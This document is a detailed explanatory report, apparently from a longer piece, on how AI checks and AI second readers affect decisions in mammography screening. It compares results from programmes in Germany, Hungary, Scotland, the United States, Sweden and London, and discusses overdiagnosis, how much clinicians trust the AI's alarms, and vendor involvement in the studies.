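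People also adopt a model's reasoning. In the study by Shi and colleagues, another group of raters saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short justification. On questions that Sonnet got wrong when it answered alone, raters with this help were right 20.6% of the time, compared with 36.7% for raters without it. On questions that Sonnet got right, raters with the help were 7.3 percentage points more accurate. Overall accuracy was nearly the same, at 61.7% with the help and 62.5% without it, even though raters with the help were much worse at correcting the model. The researchers had no record of assigning raters to the groups at random, so differences between the groups may explain part of the gap.

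### Why different errors may not improve the decision

Even when an AI finds what people miss, somebody has to recognise that it is right. At the two London centres that Warren and colleagues studied, one reader with the AI flagged 23 more of the 136 interval cancers than two human readers did, but arbitration cut this lead to four.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, studied how people handle disagreements with AI in 10 datasets, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting fake videos. People switched to the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it disagreed with them and was right, and kept their own right answer 80% of the time when it was wrong. The AI rightly disagreed in about 21 of every 100 cases and wrongly in about 13. By these figures, for every 100 cases, people corrected about seven errors, left 14 uncorrected even though the AI had the right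 answer, and changed nearly three right answers to wrong ones.

Berger and colleagues then tested another way to settle disagreements, using judgements that people had made without AI. Whenever the first person and the AI disagreed, they let the judgement of a second person, who had seen neither answer, decide. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of the cases where it was right, about twice as often as people who received its advice. But where the AI was wrong and the first person right, the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. Nobody had influenced anybody else, so the cases themselves must have misled both the AI and many of the people.

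Tie-breaking was still about 4.5 percentage points more accurate than advice on average, because the AI was right in 77% of cases. Tie-breaking needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. Its advantage also depended on people having some skill at the task. In one set of fake hotel reviews, where people alone were right only 51% of the time, tie-breaking did worse than some forms of advice with an explanation.

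Experiments on other kinds of work show a similar gap between what people and AI could achieve together and what they do. A 2024 meta-analysis led by Michelle Vaccaro combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. According to the summary in *Confirmation bias* (2025), the losses were in decision-making, while people and AI together did better at creating content. The combination tended to beat both people alone and AI alone where people were stronger, and to do worse than the AI alone where the AI was stronger. The experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no clear overall loss, which might have meant the problem was fading.

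Newer evidence gives little support to that hope. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents search for and analyse experiments with generative AI, and 420 papers met their criteria. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but they did 0.35 standard deviations worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. The second figure comes from only 171 comparisons because most experiments didn't test the AI alone. The agents may also have misread some papers. A second AI, from a different family of models, audited samples of their work, but the researchers acknowledge that the two might make similar errors.

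For a pharmacy or hospital that must keep a person in charge, the comparison with people alone matters more, because a check can be worth having even if the AI would do better by itself. But the average combines speed, accuracy and creative quality across many ways of working together, so it doesn't show how much an alarm after a decision would help. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, whereas in a second review both usually judge the same thing. Their comparison was exploratory and can't establish why the results were better.

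## Does an added AI check find breast cancers that radiologists missed?

In recent screening programmes in Hungary and Scotland, an AI check after two people had read each mammogram found about one more cancer for every 1,000 women. It is less clear whether finding these cancers made the women better off. An earlier generation of software was promoted as having the same benefit but didn't deliver it.

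### The first attempt

Computer-aided detection, or CAD, marks suspicious spots in a mammogram. Radiologists read the images first and then looked at the marks, so CAD was an early form of second review. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it in 1998, and by 2008 American radiologists were using it for 74% of mammograms, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*.

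In a 2003 experiment, *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read mammograms from 120 women, 31 of whom later developed interval cancers. With CAD, the radiologists detected 42% of these cancers instead of 32%, but they also recalled 24% of the women without cancer instead of 17%. The software put an average of 2.8 marks on each woman's images, and it marked the images of 82% of the women without cancer.

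If CAD had the same effects in ordinary screening, this trade-off would be worse, because only about five in 1,000 women screened have cancer, compared with a quarter of the women in the test. For every 2,000 women screened, radiologists would find one more cancer and recall about 140 more healthy women.

Studies of everyday use came to similar conclusions. Fenton, Taplin and colleagues estimated in 2007 that CAD led to 156 unnecessary recalls and 14 unnecessary biopsies for each extra cancer found, according to the National Cancer Institute. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) compared 495,818 mammograms read with CAD to 129,807 read without it and again found no improvement in accuracy. The ASCO Post's *Study Finds No Improvement in Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography* reports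 that radiologists using CAD found more ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells that have not spread beyond a milk duct, but no more invasive cancer.

Some radiologists in the 2015 study worked both with and without CAD, and their odds of detecting a cancer were about half as high with it. The confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.29 to 0.97, so the true effect could have been small. In AuntMinnie's *Breast CAD specialists respond to JNCI study*, a specialist named Berg suggested that radiologists might have become complacent about subtle masses, which CAD marked less reliably than calcium deposits. The number of false marks probably mattered too, because a radiologist who dismisses two or three marks for nearly every healthy woman has little reason to take the next one seriously.

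CAD did better in a large British trial. In *Single Reading with Computer-Aided Detection for Screening Mammography* (2008), Gilbert, Astley and colleagues found that one reader with CAD detected nearly as many cancers as two readers without it. But they didn't test whether CAD helps when two people already read every image.

### The German safety net

Vara MG, the software in the German screening programme, raises far fewer alarms than CAD did. In PRAIM, the study that Eisemann and colleagues ran at 12 screening sites, the software scored 3,959 of the 260,739 examinations in the AI group (1.5%) as highly suspicious. Radiologists using the software had already called 1,726 of these suspicious, so they saw no alert. The other 2,233 triggered alerts, which led radiologists to change 1,077 readings and resulted in 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses.

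If either reader finds an examination suspicious, initially or after changing a reading, both readers discuss it with at least one head radiologist in a consensus conference before any recall. The conferences dismissed about half of the suspicions that followed an alert.

Radiologists found one cancer for every 11 alerts. About 38% of the recalls that followed an alert led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with 14.5% of all recalls in the AI group. The 204 cancers found after alerts were 12% of the 1,679 found by screening in that group.

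In 152,970 of the examinations, only one of the two radiologists used the software, so the other might have caught some of these cancers without an alert. Eisemann and colleagues show an example of a cancer that both radiologists missed before the alert, but their totals don't count such cases separately. The 12% is therefore an upper limit on the share of cancers that the alerts added.

The study's main result, a 17.6% higher detection rate with AI, comes from a different comparison. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use Vara MG or their usual software, and examinations that neither reader read with Vara MG formed the control group. Radiologists could see the AI's "normal" tags before choosing, so some read the tagged examinations in Vara MG and switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because it had better tools for examining suspicious images. This moved cancers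 into the control group and made the AI's benefit look smaller than it was.

The researchers learned of the habit while they were still collecting data, and they changed their analysis. They gave more weight to examinations that could plausibly have ended up in either group, based on which radiologists read them and whether the AI had tagged them normal. The uncorrected detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.0 in the control group, a difference of about 8%. The corrected rates were 6.7 and 5.7, and the confidence interval for the increase was 5.7% to 30.8%.

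More than half of the reported increase therefore comes from the correction. The correction may well be right, since the bias it removes was real and worked against the AI. Eisemann and colleagues also repeated the analysis with a placebo in place of the AI and found a difference of only 0.8%. But the confidence interval ran from roughly minus 10% to plus 12%, so this check could have missed a bias of several percent.

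The 17.6% also doesn't measure the effect of the alerts. The 204 cancers are 0.8 per 1,000 women, while the corrected difference between the groups is 1.0 per 1,000. Even if the other reader would have missed all 204, the alerts wouldn't account for the whole difference, though chance could explain the remaining 0.2. The recall rates also suggest that something else had an effect. The alerts led to about two recalls per 1,000 women, yet the AI group's corrected recall rate was slightly lower than the control group's, at 37.4 against 38.3 per 1,000. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the "normal" tags made radiologists less likely to recall healthy women.

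### Checking after two people have finished

The extra cancers an AI helps find are easier to count if nobody sees its result until the human decision is final. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) describes how MaMMa Klinika, a Hungarian screening service with four sites, introduced such a check in stages. If double reading did not lead to a recall but software called Mia flagged the examination, an experienced radiologist reviewed it with the suspicious areas marked.

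During the pilots, Mia flagged 1,024 of 9,112 examinations. Three radiologists reviewed each flagged case, and one of them made the final decision after considering all three opinions. They recalled 22 women, 13 of whom had cancer. In routine use, with a stricter threshold, Mia flagged 1,186 of 15,953 examinations, and a single radiologist reviewed each flagged case. These reviews led to 48 recalls, which found 11 cancers.

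In routine use, the check found about half as many extra cancers per 1,000 women as in the pilots (0.7 instead of 1.4), and it needed 4.4 recalls for each cancer instead of 1.7. The stricter threshold probably wasn't the main reason, because Ng and colleagues calculated that an even stricter one would have flagged only 274 examinations in the pilots and still found 11 of the 13 cancers. One radiologist may have judged the alarms less well than three did, but with so few cancers the drop could also be due to chance.

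The same calculation for routine use suggests that the clinic was still reviewing more alarms than it needed to. The strictest threshold would have cut reviews from 1,186 to 457 and the number of healthy women recalled from 37 to 14, but the clinic would have found one fewer cancer.

In Scotland, the GEMINI study used a later version of Mia in the same way. Ordinary double reading had found 106 cancers among 10,889 women, and the AI check added 11, an increase of 10.4%. It also increased recalls by 11.3% and the reading workload by 6%, as de Vries and colleagues report. Because 11 is a small number, a repeat of the check on as many women could plausibly find anywhere from about five to 20 extra cancers through chance variation alone.

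For four of the 11 cancers, "missed" isn't quite the right word, because one of the first two readers had suspected cancer and an arbitrator had decided against recall. In these cases, the AI alarm prompted another review of a suspicion that a person had already raised. The senior readers who reviewed the alarms also had instructions to recall women with subtle changes as well as obvious ones. Some of the benefit may have come from this lower threshold for recall, and another review by senior readers might have found a few of the cancers without the AI.

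In GEMINI, only the extra AI check was used live, and it added work. Press coverage such as University of Aberdeen's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent* can easily give the impression that the hospital found more cancers with less work, because it pairs the 10.4% increase in detection with a possible workload cut of more than 30%. That saving comes from a simulation in which the AI also replaces the second reader whenever it agrees with the first reader that a woman needs no recall.

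De Vries and colleagues assessed 17 arrangements, 16 of them at least partly simulated. A simulation can't show whether people read differently when they know a colleague won't check their work. The 31% saving applies only if one person reviews each alarm. It falls to 25% with two reviewers and 19% with three, and the live study used two or three.

GEMINI also left out some women because Mia couldn't assess about 10% of the mammograms it received, which fell outside its intended use. The gain across everyone screened would therefore be smaller.

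### A specialist's second look in American clinics

In the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, an AI check has more errors to catch. The imaging company RadNet uses software from DeepHealth at two points. The radiologist first reads the images with the AI's marks and suspicion rating. If the radiologist decides not to recall the patient but the AI's score is above a set threshold, the examination goes to a breast imaging specialist. If the specialist agrees with the AI, they discuss the case with the first radiologist, who makes the final decision.

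*Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow* (Louis, Wakelin and colleagues, 2026) compared 370,692 examinations from before 109 sites adopted the AI workflow with 208,891 from after. Specialists reviewed 16,763 of the later examinations, or 8%. Detection rose from 4.6 to 5.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations, and the recall rate rose from 10.6% to 11.1%. Detection rose by about the same proportion for Black women as for white women, and for women with dense breasts, in which tumours are harder to see, as for other women.

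Louis and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of the specialist's review from that of the AI's marks during the first reading, so the result reflects both advice before the decision and review after it. The study also compared two periods, so other changes between them could have contributed to the increase. The increase remained after the researchers adjusted for the women's age, ethnicity and breast density and for which radiologist read the images.

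Comparing women who pay for an AI check with women who don't can overstate its benefit. *Women Pay for AI to Boost Mammogram Findings*, a release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), describes 10 practices that offered a paid version of the programme, which included AI and a specialist's review. The detection rate was 43% higher among women who paid than among those who didn't. RSNA attributes about half of that difference, 21 percentage points, to the AI programme and the rest to women at higher risk of cancer being more likely to sign up. The comparison by Louis and colleagues avoids this problem because every eligible woman got the AI check free, as Radiology Business' *RadNet touts results from largest real-world analysis of AI-powered breast cancer screening* reports.

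### What each extra cancer costs

The table compares the programmes. The American numbers are estimates from the difference between the two periods.

| Programme | Alarms people reviewed | Extra recalls | Extra cancers | Alarms per extra cancer | Recalls per extra cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 2,233 | 541 | at most 204 | 11 | 2.7 |
| Hungary, pilots | 1,024 | 22 | 13 | 79 | 1.7 |
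| Hungary, routine use | 1,186 | 48 | 11 | 108 | 4.4 |
| Scotland | 1,345 | 55 | 11 | 122 | 5.0 |
| United States | 16,763 | about 1,250 | about 207 | unknown | 6.0 |

The numbers of recalls per extra cancer include the woman who has cancer, but they are still far below the 156 unnecessary recalls that Fenton and colleagues estimated for CAD. In Scotland, about one in five recalls from the AI check found a cancer, similar to the rate in the ordinary screening it supplemented.

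The German alerts seem much more efficient than the Hungarian and Scottish ones partly because they come at an earlier stage. The German software alerts a single radiologist, possibly before a colleague has caught the same error. In Hungary and Scotland, two people had already found most of the cancers, so a larger share of the remaining alarms had to be false. The threshold also affects the comparison, since radiologists in Germany saw an alert in 0.9% of examinations, while the software in Scotland flagged 12.4% for another look.

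DeepHealth published a further analysis of the American data in July 2026, which Axente (2026) summarises for the company in *Study Shows AI Can Bring Specialist-Level Breast Cancer Detection to More Patients*. Among general radiologists, who read about 70% of American screening mammograms, detection rose from 3.76 to 4.99 cancers per 1,000 examinations with the AI check, and the recall rate rose from 9.06% to 10.40%. That is about 11 extra recalls for each extra cancer, nearly twice the overall figure. Before the change, only about one in 30 of these radiologists' recalls found a cancer, so the extra recalls still compare well with their ordinary ones.

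Companies that sell the software did much of this research. Employees of Kheiron Medical Technologies, which developed Mia, co-wrote the Hungarian study, and DeepHealth employees wrote most of the American one. DeepHealth has since taken over Kheiron, so it now owns the software used in three of the four programmes. In Scotland, hospital and university researchers analysed the data in a workspace that the software's developer couldn't access, although some of its employees were co-authors. Vara employees took part in the German study.

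### Would the added cancers have caused harm?

Finding a cancer helps a woman only if the cancer would otherwise have harmed her and earlier treatment works better than later treatment. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause symptoms in her lifetime. Diagnosing one of these is called overdiagnosis, and it can lead to surgery, radiotherapy or years of medication with no benefit. Since doctors treat nearly every cancer they find, they can't tell which patients would have been fine without treatment.

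The worry is greatest for DCIS, which may or may not become invasive. In Germany, 61 of the 204 cancers found after an alert (30%) were DCIS, compared with 17% of cancers in the control group. In the corrected comparison of the two groups, DCIS rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women, while invasive cancer rose from 4.8 to 5.2, an increase that could be due to chance. More than half of the overall increase was therefore DCIS. CAD had produced a similar pattern in the study by Lehman and colleagues.

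The German results on tumour grade, a measure of how abnormal the cells look, are harder to interpret. Radiologists in the AI group found 30% more invasive cancers of grade 1, which tend to grow slowly, and 29% fewer of grade 3, which tend to grow fast. More grade 1 cancers would fit with overdiagnosis, but an alert can't reduce the number of grade 3 cancers present at screening. That drop is more likely due to chance, incomplete records or a difference between the groups that the correction didn't remove. The same problems could affect the grade 1 result.

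Results from the smaller programmes are more reassuring. Seven of the 11 extra cancers in Scotland were invasive, six of them grade 2 and one grade 3. Of the four cases of DCIS, three were high-grade, the kind most likely to become invasive. Of the 24 extra cancers in Hungary, 15 were confirmed as invasive and three as DCIS. Ng and colleagues had no information on the other six, and their figure of 83.3% invasive leaves these out.

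Researchers can also test whether the AI finds cancers that matter by running it on old mammograms. Interval cancers are often found because the woman notices symptoms, so finding one earlier is unlikely to be overdiagnosis. *Comparing Prognostic Factors of Cancers Identified by Artificial Intelligence* examined the original screening mammograms of 293 British women who later had interval cancers. The AI flagged 93 of them, while the first human reader had flagged 21.

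In *Diagnostic capabilities of artificial intelligence as an additional reader*, Seker, Koyluoglu and colleagues (2024) used AI to examine past mammograms from a Turkish screening programme. Of 105 women with breast cancer, 24 had earlier mammograms that the AI flagged, taken on average 30 months before diagnosis. The AI also flagged 7.1% of the mammograms from women without cancer.

These studies show that some of the cancers an AI flags would have surfaced later. They can't show how many would never have surfaced, because the researchers started with women who eventually received a diagnosis. If a cancer never caused symptoms and no later screen detected it, the AI's flag would count as a false alarm in such data, even if a biopsy would have confirmed the cancer.

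Individual cases can't settle the question either. Yvonne Cook, from Aberdeen, had a small grade 2 tumour that doctors found only because of the AI check in GEMINI. She had two operations, radiotherapy and hormone treatment, and she believes that a later diagnosis would have meant more invasive surgery and perhaps chemotherapy. The University of Aberdeen describes the tumour as aggressive, so she may well be right, but nobody can observe what would have happened without the treatment.

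The best test is whether interval and advanced cancers become less common among women whose mammograms had the extra check. They should if the AI mostly finds dangerous cancers earlier, but if it mostly finds harmless ones, screening will detect more cancers while later cancers stay about as common. The Hungarian researchers had only two to nine months of follow-up, and neither the Scottish nor the American study had enough to count interval cancers. Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned women to AI-supported or ordinary screening, but it used the AI to decide whether one or two people should read each mammogram, so it can't isolate the effect of an added check.

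Eisemann and colleagues planned to follow the German women for two to three years, including those with the 1,156 alerts that radiologists had dismissed. If one of these women developed an invasive interval cancer at the spot the AI had marked, a radiologist had dismissed a correct alert. If few of them developed cancer, the radiologists were right to dismiss most of the alerts, and may have spared some women the diagnosis of a harmless cancer.

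## What happens when AI replaces the second human reader?

In two large Swedish studies, screening with AI found at least as many cancers as screening by two radiologists, with about half as many human readings. In the London study, where human arbiters made the final decisions, most of the AI's extra detections were lost.

Replacing the second human reader is a harder test for the AI than the arrangements in Germany, Hungary and Scotland, which kept both human readers, because the AI first has to make up for the cancers the second person would have found. A screening service may still want the change even if detection stays the same, because it saves work. Warren and colleagues cite a 30% shortage of clinical radiologists in the UK, which the Royal College of Radiologists expects to reach 40% by 2028.

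*Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* cites estimates that double reading with arbitration raises cancer detection by 6% to 15%. It also lists the cost of two experts per mammogram and the shortage of readers as reasons why services struggle to sustain double reading. By these estimates, a service that dropped its second reader without a replacement would miss roughly 6% to 13% of the cancers it now finds.

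In these studies, "non-inferior" means that AI did not do worse than the usual method by more than a margin the researchers chose in advance. In one of the Swedish studies, that margin was a 15% fall in cancers detected. Replacing the second reader with an AI that never flagged anything might have caused a smaller fall than that. The estimates and their confidence intervals are therefore more informative than the label.

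### The MASAI trial

MASAI was the first randomised trial of AI in breast screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that software called Transpara gave each examination in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which were 7.2% of the total.

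The radiologists saw the score in their worklist before they opened the images. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, and radiologists were supposed to switch the marks on only after reading the images without them. They had instructions to recall every woman in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, but they recalled 39% of that group.

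MASAI therefore does not isolate the effect of second review. Only the marks resemble a check on a human decision, and nobody can tell how much they contributed. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues deliberately showed radiologists the scores in advance. They explain in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that they expected a high score to make radiologists more willing to recall a woman and a low score to make them less willing.

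Radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, or 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 women. They recalled almost the same number of women without cancer in the two groups, 772 and 765 respectively. The AI group needed 61,248 readings, 44% fewer than the control group's 109,692.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's main outcome, the number of interval cancers, after two years of follow-up. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the control group, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the result counts as non-inferior.

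*AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), a press release reprinted by ecancer, says that AI reduced later diagnoses by 12%. That claim is too strong because the fall was not statistically significant, as an expert panel notes in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. The trial gives good evidence that a screening service can drop nearly half of its human readings without a large rise in interval cancers, but it doesn't establish whether those cancers became rarer.

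Sensitivity was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group, a difference that chance would rarely produce. Specificity was 98.5% in both. The sensitivity figures need some care because they are the cancers found at screening as a share of those cancers plus the interval cancers (338 of 420 with AI and 262 of 355 without).

Random assignment should have given the two groups similar numbers of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed 65 more in the AI group. Screening found 76 more cancers in that group, and only 11 fewer appeared over the next two years. The extra 65 are probably a mixture of cancers found early and overdiagnosis, both of which raise measured sensitivity. If most were found early, the AI group should have fewer cancers at later screening rounds.

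The types of cancer found give mixed evidence on whether the extra detection is useful. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and most of the increase was in small tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Hernström and colleagues take this as a sign of useful early detection, but grade 1 tumours account for 33 of the 53. The AI group had 12 more high-grade DCIS cases and no more low-grade ones, which is more encouraging than the German results.

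The interval cancers in the AI group also looked less dangerous. Of these, 38 were larger than two centimetres, compared with 48 in the control group, and 43 were of more aggressive subtypes, compared with 59. Gommers and colleagues report these counts descriptively and do not claim that the differences are statistically significant.

Detection was 20% higher in the AI group among the first 80,000 women and 29% higher over the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the gap grew because the radiologists had learned to work with the software and trusted it more. Chance probably played a part too. Subtracting the early counts from the final ones suggests that the control group's detection rate fell from 5.1 per 1,000 among the first 80,000 women to about 4.6 among the later ones. Learning to use AI wouldn't explain that drop, unless the same radiologists had become worse at reading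 without it.

MASAI used one version of one program and one make of X-ray machine. Nearly all of its 16 radiologists had years of experience, and only those with more than two years could read alone. A less experienced team might lose more when the second reader is removed. Newer software may help a little. In Norwegian data, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that a later version of Transpara gave the top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1% with the version MASAI used. The share of interval cancers with the top score stayed at about 45%. The update would therefore send more of the cancers that screening already finds to two readers, but no more of those it misses.

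### One radiologist and an AI in Stockholm

ScreenTrustCAD, a study at Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm, tested replacement more directly (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*). Two radiologists and a program from the company Lunit read the mammograms of 55,581 women without seeing each other's results. If any of the three flagged an examination, two radiologists discussed it, with access to the AI's score and marks, and decided whether to recall the woman.

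Since every woman had all three readings, the researchers could count what each combination of readers would have found.

| First readers | Examinations discussed | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |

The AI flagged 19 cancers that neither radiologist had flagged, and marked each in the right place. The second radiologist flagged eight that the first radiologist and the AI had both missed. Replacing the second radiologist with the AI would therefore have found 11 more cancers, an increase of 4% with a confidence interval from 0% to 9%. Even no increase would be far better than removing the second radiologist without a replacement.

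The table also shows how much a second radiologist adds once AI is in use. A second radiologist would have to read all 55,581 examinations again to find those eight cancers, or nearly 7,000 for each cancer. Without AI, a second reader finds one extra cancer in about every 2,300 examinations, according to a meta-analysis that Lång and colleagues cite. Eight is a small number and the two figures come from different programmes, but a service short of radiologists could well decide to use the second reader's time elsewhere.

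One weakness is that the discussions weren't held as they would be in a real replacement. When only the AI had flagged a case, the radiologists in the discussion knew that two colleagues had seen nothing wrong. Dembrower and colleagues think this made the radiologists too ready to dismiss the AI's flag, and that the study therefore understated what the AI could do. The study also couldn't compare interval cancers between arrangements, because the same women went through all of them. Lunit reimbursed some of the hospital's costs.

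*Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, a later analysis by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, supports the suspicion that radiologists gave the AI's alarms too little weight. The radiologists recalled 14.2% of the women whom one radiologist alone had flagged, but 4.6% of those whom the AI alone had flagged. Yet among the women recalled, 22% of those flagged by the AI alone had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those flagged by one radiologist alone.

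Selection explains part of that gap. If radiologists accept only the most convincing AI alarms, a larger share of the women they recall will have cancer. Counting all the flagged cases avoids this problem, and the AI still has the higher rate, with 19 cancers in 1,886 cases against nine in 1,858. The AI's true figure may be higher, since nobody biopsied the women whose AI alarms the radiologists dismissed.

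The radiologists also gave little weight to the AI when it found nothing. When both first readers had flagged a case and the AI had not, the discussion led to recall 57.2% of the time, and nine of the 360 women recalled had cancer. When the AI and one radiologist had flagged a case, the discussion led to recall only 38.6% of the time, but 61 of the 244 women recalled had cancer. A panel that trusted the AI more could have spared many healthy women a recall, but it would have risked missing some of those nine cancers.

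### What arbitration did in London

The London study by Warren and colleagues also examined arbitration in the NHS. It compared a human arm, which used the two original readers, with an AI arm, in which Google's software replaced the second reader. Of the 50,000 women, 45,602 were suitable for analysis, and 22 experienced readers arbitrated 8,732 cases. These arbitrators looked at the current and earlier images before they saw the first reader's notes and the AI's marks.

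The table gives the share of women whom at least one reader flagged before arbitration, and the share recalled after it.

| | Two people, before | Two people, after | Person and AI, before | Person and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at the original screen | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Cancers found at the next screen | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
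| Women without cancer | 8.7% | 3.5% | 11.8% | 3.2% |

The 100% figure is true by definition, because the service could find a cancer at the original screen only if one of its readers had flagged it.

After arbitration, the AI arm's lead on the later cancers was only about three percentage points. Overall sensitivity was 49.2% in the AI arm and 48.0% in the human arm, and the confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.7 to 3.2 points. The AI arm was non-inferior, but it may not have been better.

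Using simulations, Kelly and colleagues had estimated that replacing the second reader with the same version of the software would raise detection by 17.7%. In London, the software raised detection by about 17% before arbitration, but by under 3% after it. The two studies included different groups of women, but the arbiters' decisions probably explain most of the shortfall.

A simulated gain also depends on which reader the AI replaces. In *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, the second readers were more experienced than the first readers and found more cancers, so the researchers expected detection to be lower when AI replaced them. Average figures may therefore understate the loss in detection at a hospital that pairs a junior first reader with a senior second reader.

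### Ninety-three correct alarms

The London arbiters rejected correct AI recalls for 93 women. The service had found cancer in 13 of these women at the time, another 28 later had interval cancers, and 52 had cancers that appeared at the next screen. Most were therefore hard cases that the original readers had also passed as normal.

It is generous to call the 36 alarms "correct" when the software had marked the wrong place. An arbiter who saw nothing suspicious at the marked spot had judged it properly. A recall might still have led to a diagnosis, but only if further tests happened to find a cancer elsewhere.

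In nine cases the cancer's location was unknown. In the other 48, the software had marked a cancer. In 24 of these it had marked nothing else, in 20 it had also marked harmless areas, and in four it had found one cancer but missed another. If the arbiters had accepted all 48, sensitivity in the AI arm would have been about 56% instead of 49%. Better handling of the alarms could not have raised it further, and arbiters who accepted more alarms would also have recalled more healthy women.

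Earlier images probably account for some of the rejections. Three-quarters of the 93 women had them, compared with about half of all the women whose cases went to arbitration in the AI arm. An arbiter who saw that a feature hadn't changed in three years had a reason to dismiss it, and knew that the software had not analyzed the older image. But when asked whether the earlier images had changed their decision, arbiters said yes about as often in these cases as in others.

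The display didn't help either, because the software drew boxes without showing a confidence level or the type of abnormality. In the 93 cases, it drew an average of 1.27 boxes in the wrong place, compared with 0.52 across all women with cancer. Only one of the 22 readers had used AI before the study. Afterwards, 15 of the 21 who answered a survey said they "somewhat trusted" it, the second-lowest of five options, and over half complained that it flagged too many calcium deposits.

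About 93% of the arbitrated cases involved no cancer. Arbiters who see mostly false alarms will reject some true ones, and in this study their scepticism kept the recall rate slightly below that of two human readers. Since the decisions affected no patients, the arbiters may also have behaved differently than they would in a clinic.

### Where the saved work goes

Replacing the second reader with AI halved the number of ordinary readings in London. The reduction is 46% after counting the women whose images the software couldn't process, since two people would still have to read those images.

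But the number of arbitrations rose, from 891 to 2,158 at one centre (142%) and from 2,558 to 3,125 at the other (22%). At the first centre, only disagreements went to arbitration, and the software's decisions differed from the first reader's much more often than a second human reader's had. The second centre arbitrated every proposed recall, so many of the cases the software flagged would have gone to arbitration anyway.

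Warren and colleagues estimate that reading time would fall by 36% at the first centre and 44% at the second if an arbitration takes five times as long as a reading, but their published counts give a reduction of about a third at both centres under the same assumption. The saving is substantial either way. At the first centre, each extra arbitration would have to take 18 times as long as a reading to cancel the saving.

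However, Warren and colleagues point out that different professional groups may do the reading and the arbitration. If only a few senior staff at a centre arbitrate, more than doubling their cases could create a new bottleneck while staff who only read have time to spare.

In Stockholm, replacing one radiologist with AI would have increased discussions by 21%, which Dembrower and colleagues convert to 1,562 more discussions and 100,000 fewer readings for every 100,000 women. In MASAI, the share of examinations that went to a consensus meeting hardly changed, at 3.8% with AI and 3.7% without, probably because a high score didn't send a case to a meeting unless a radiologist had doubts. This keeps meetings rare, but when an examination has only one reader, that person can dismiss a correct alarm without anyone else knowing.

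### Leaving some mammograms unread

A service could avoid more readings by letting software clear the examinations it scores as lowest risk. MASAI gives an idea of how many cancers this would miss, although a radiologist read every examination in the trial. Among the first 39,996 women in the AI group, 30,464 had scores from 1 to 7. Lång and colleagues report that radiologists found six cancers among them, one for about every 5,000 readings. If nobody had read those examinations, the service would have avoided about two-thirds of its remaining readings and missed six of the 244 cancers found at screening.

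The real loss could be larger because the radiologists knew that these women had low scores and may have overlooked other cancers as a result. Some women also came to screening with a lump or another symptom, which can justify a recall even if the software finds nothing in the image. A service that left mammograms unread would need another way to identify those women.

If AI had been the only reader in ScreenTrustCAD, no human would have read 94% of the mammograms, and two radiologists would have discussed the rest. Screening would have found 246 cancers instead of 250, with 47% fewer recalls. Dembrower and colleagues say that any service considering this would first need a way to take account of earlier mammograms, symptoms and medical history. The result also depends on the study's discussions, in which the radiologists knew what two human readers had thought. With AI alone, they would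 not have those opinions.

### Trials under way

The largest trial so far of replacing a human reader with AI has just begun in England. The trial, called EDITH, tests whether AI can replace one of the two people who now read each mammogram, according to *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection* (2026) in the Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman. It launched on November 23, 2026, with £10 million in funding and plans to include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). Recruitment started in Cambridge, the first of 30 planned sites, and there are no results yet.

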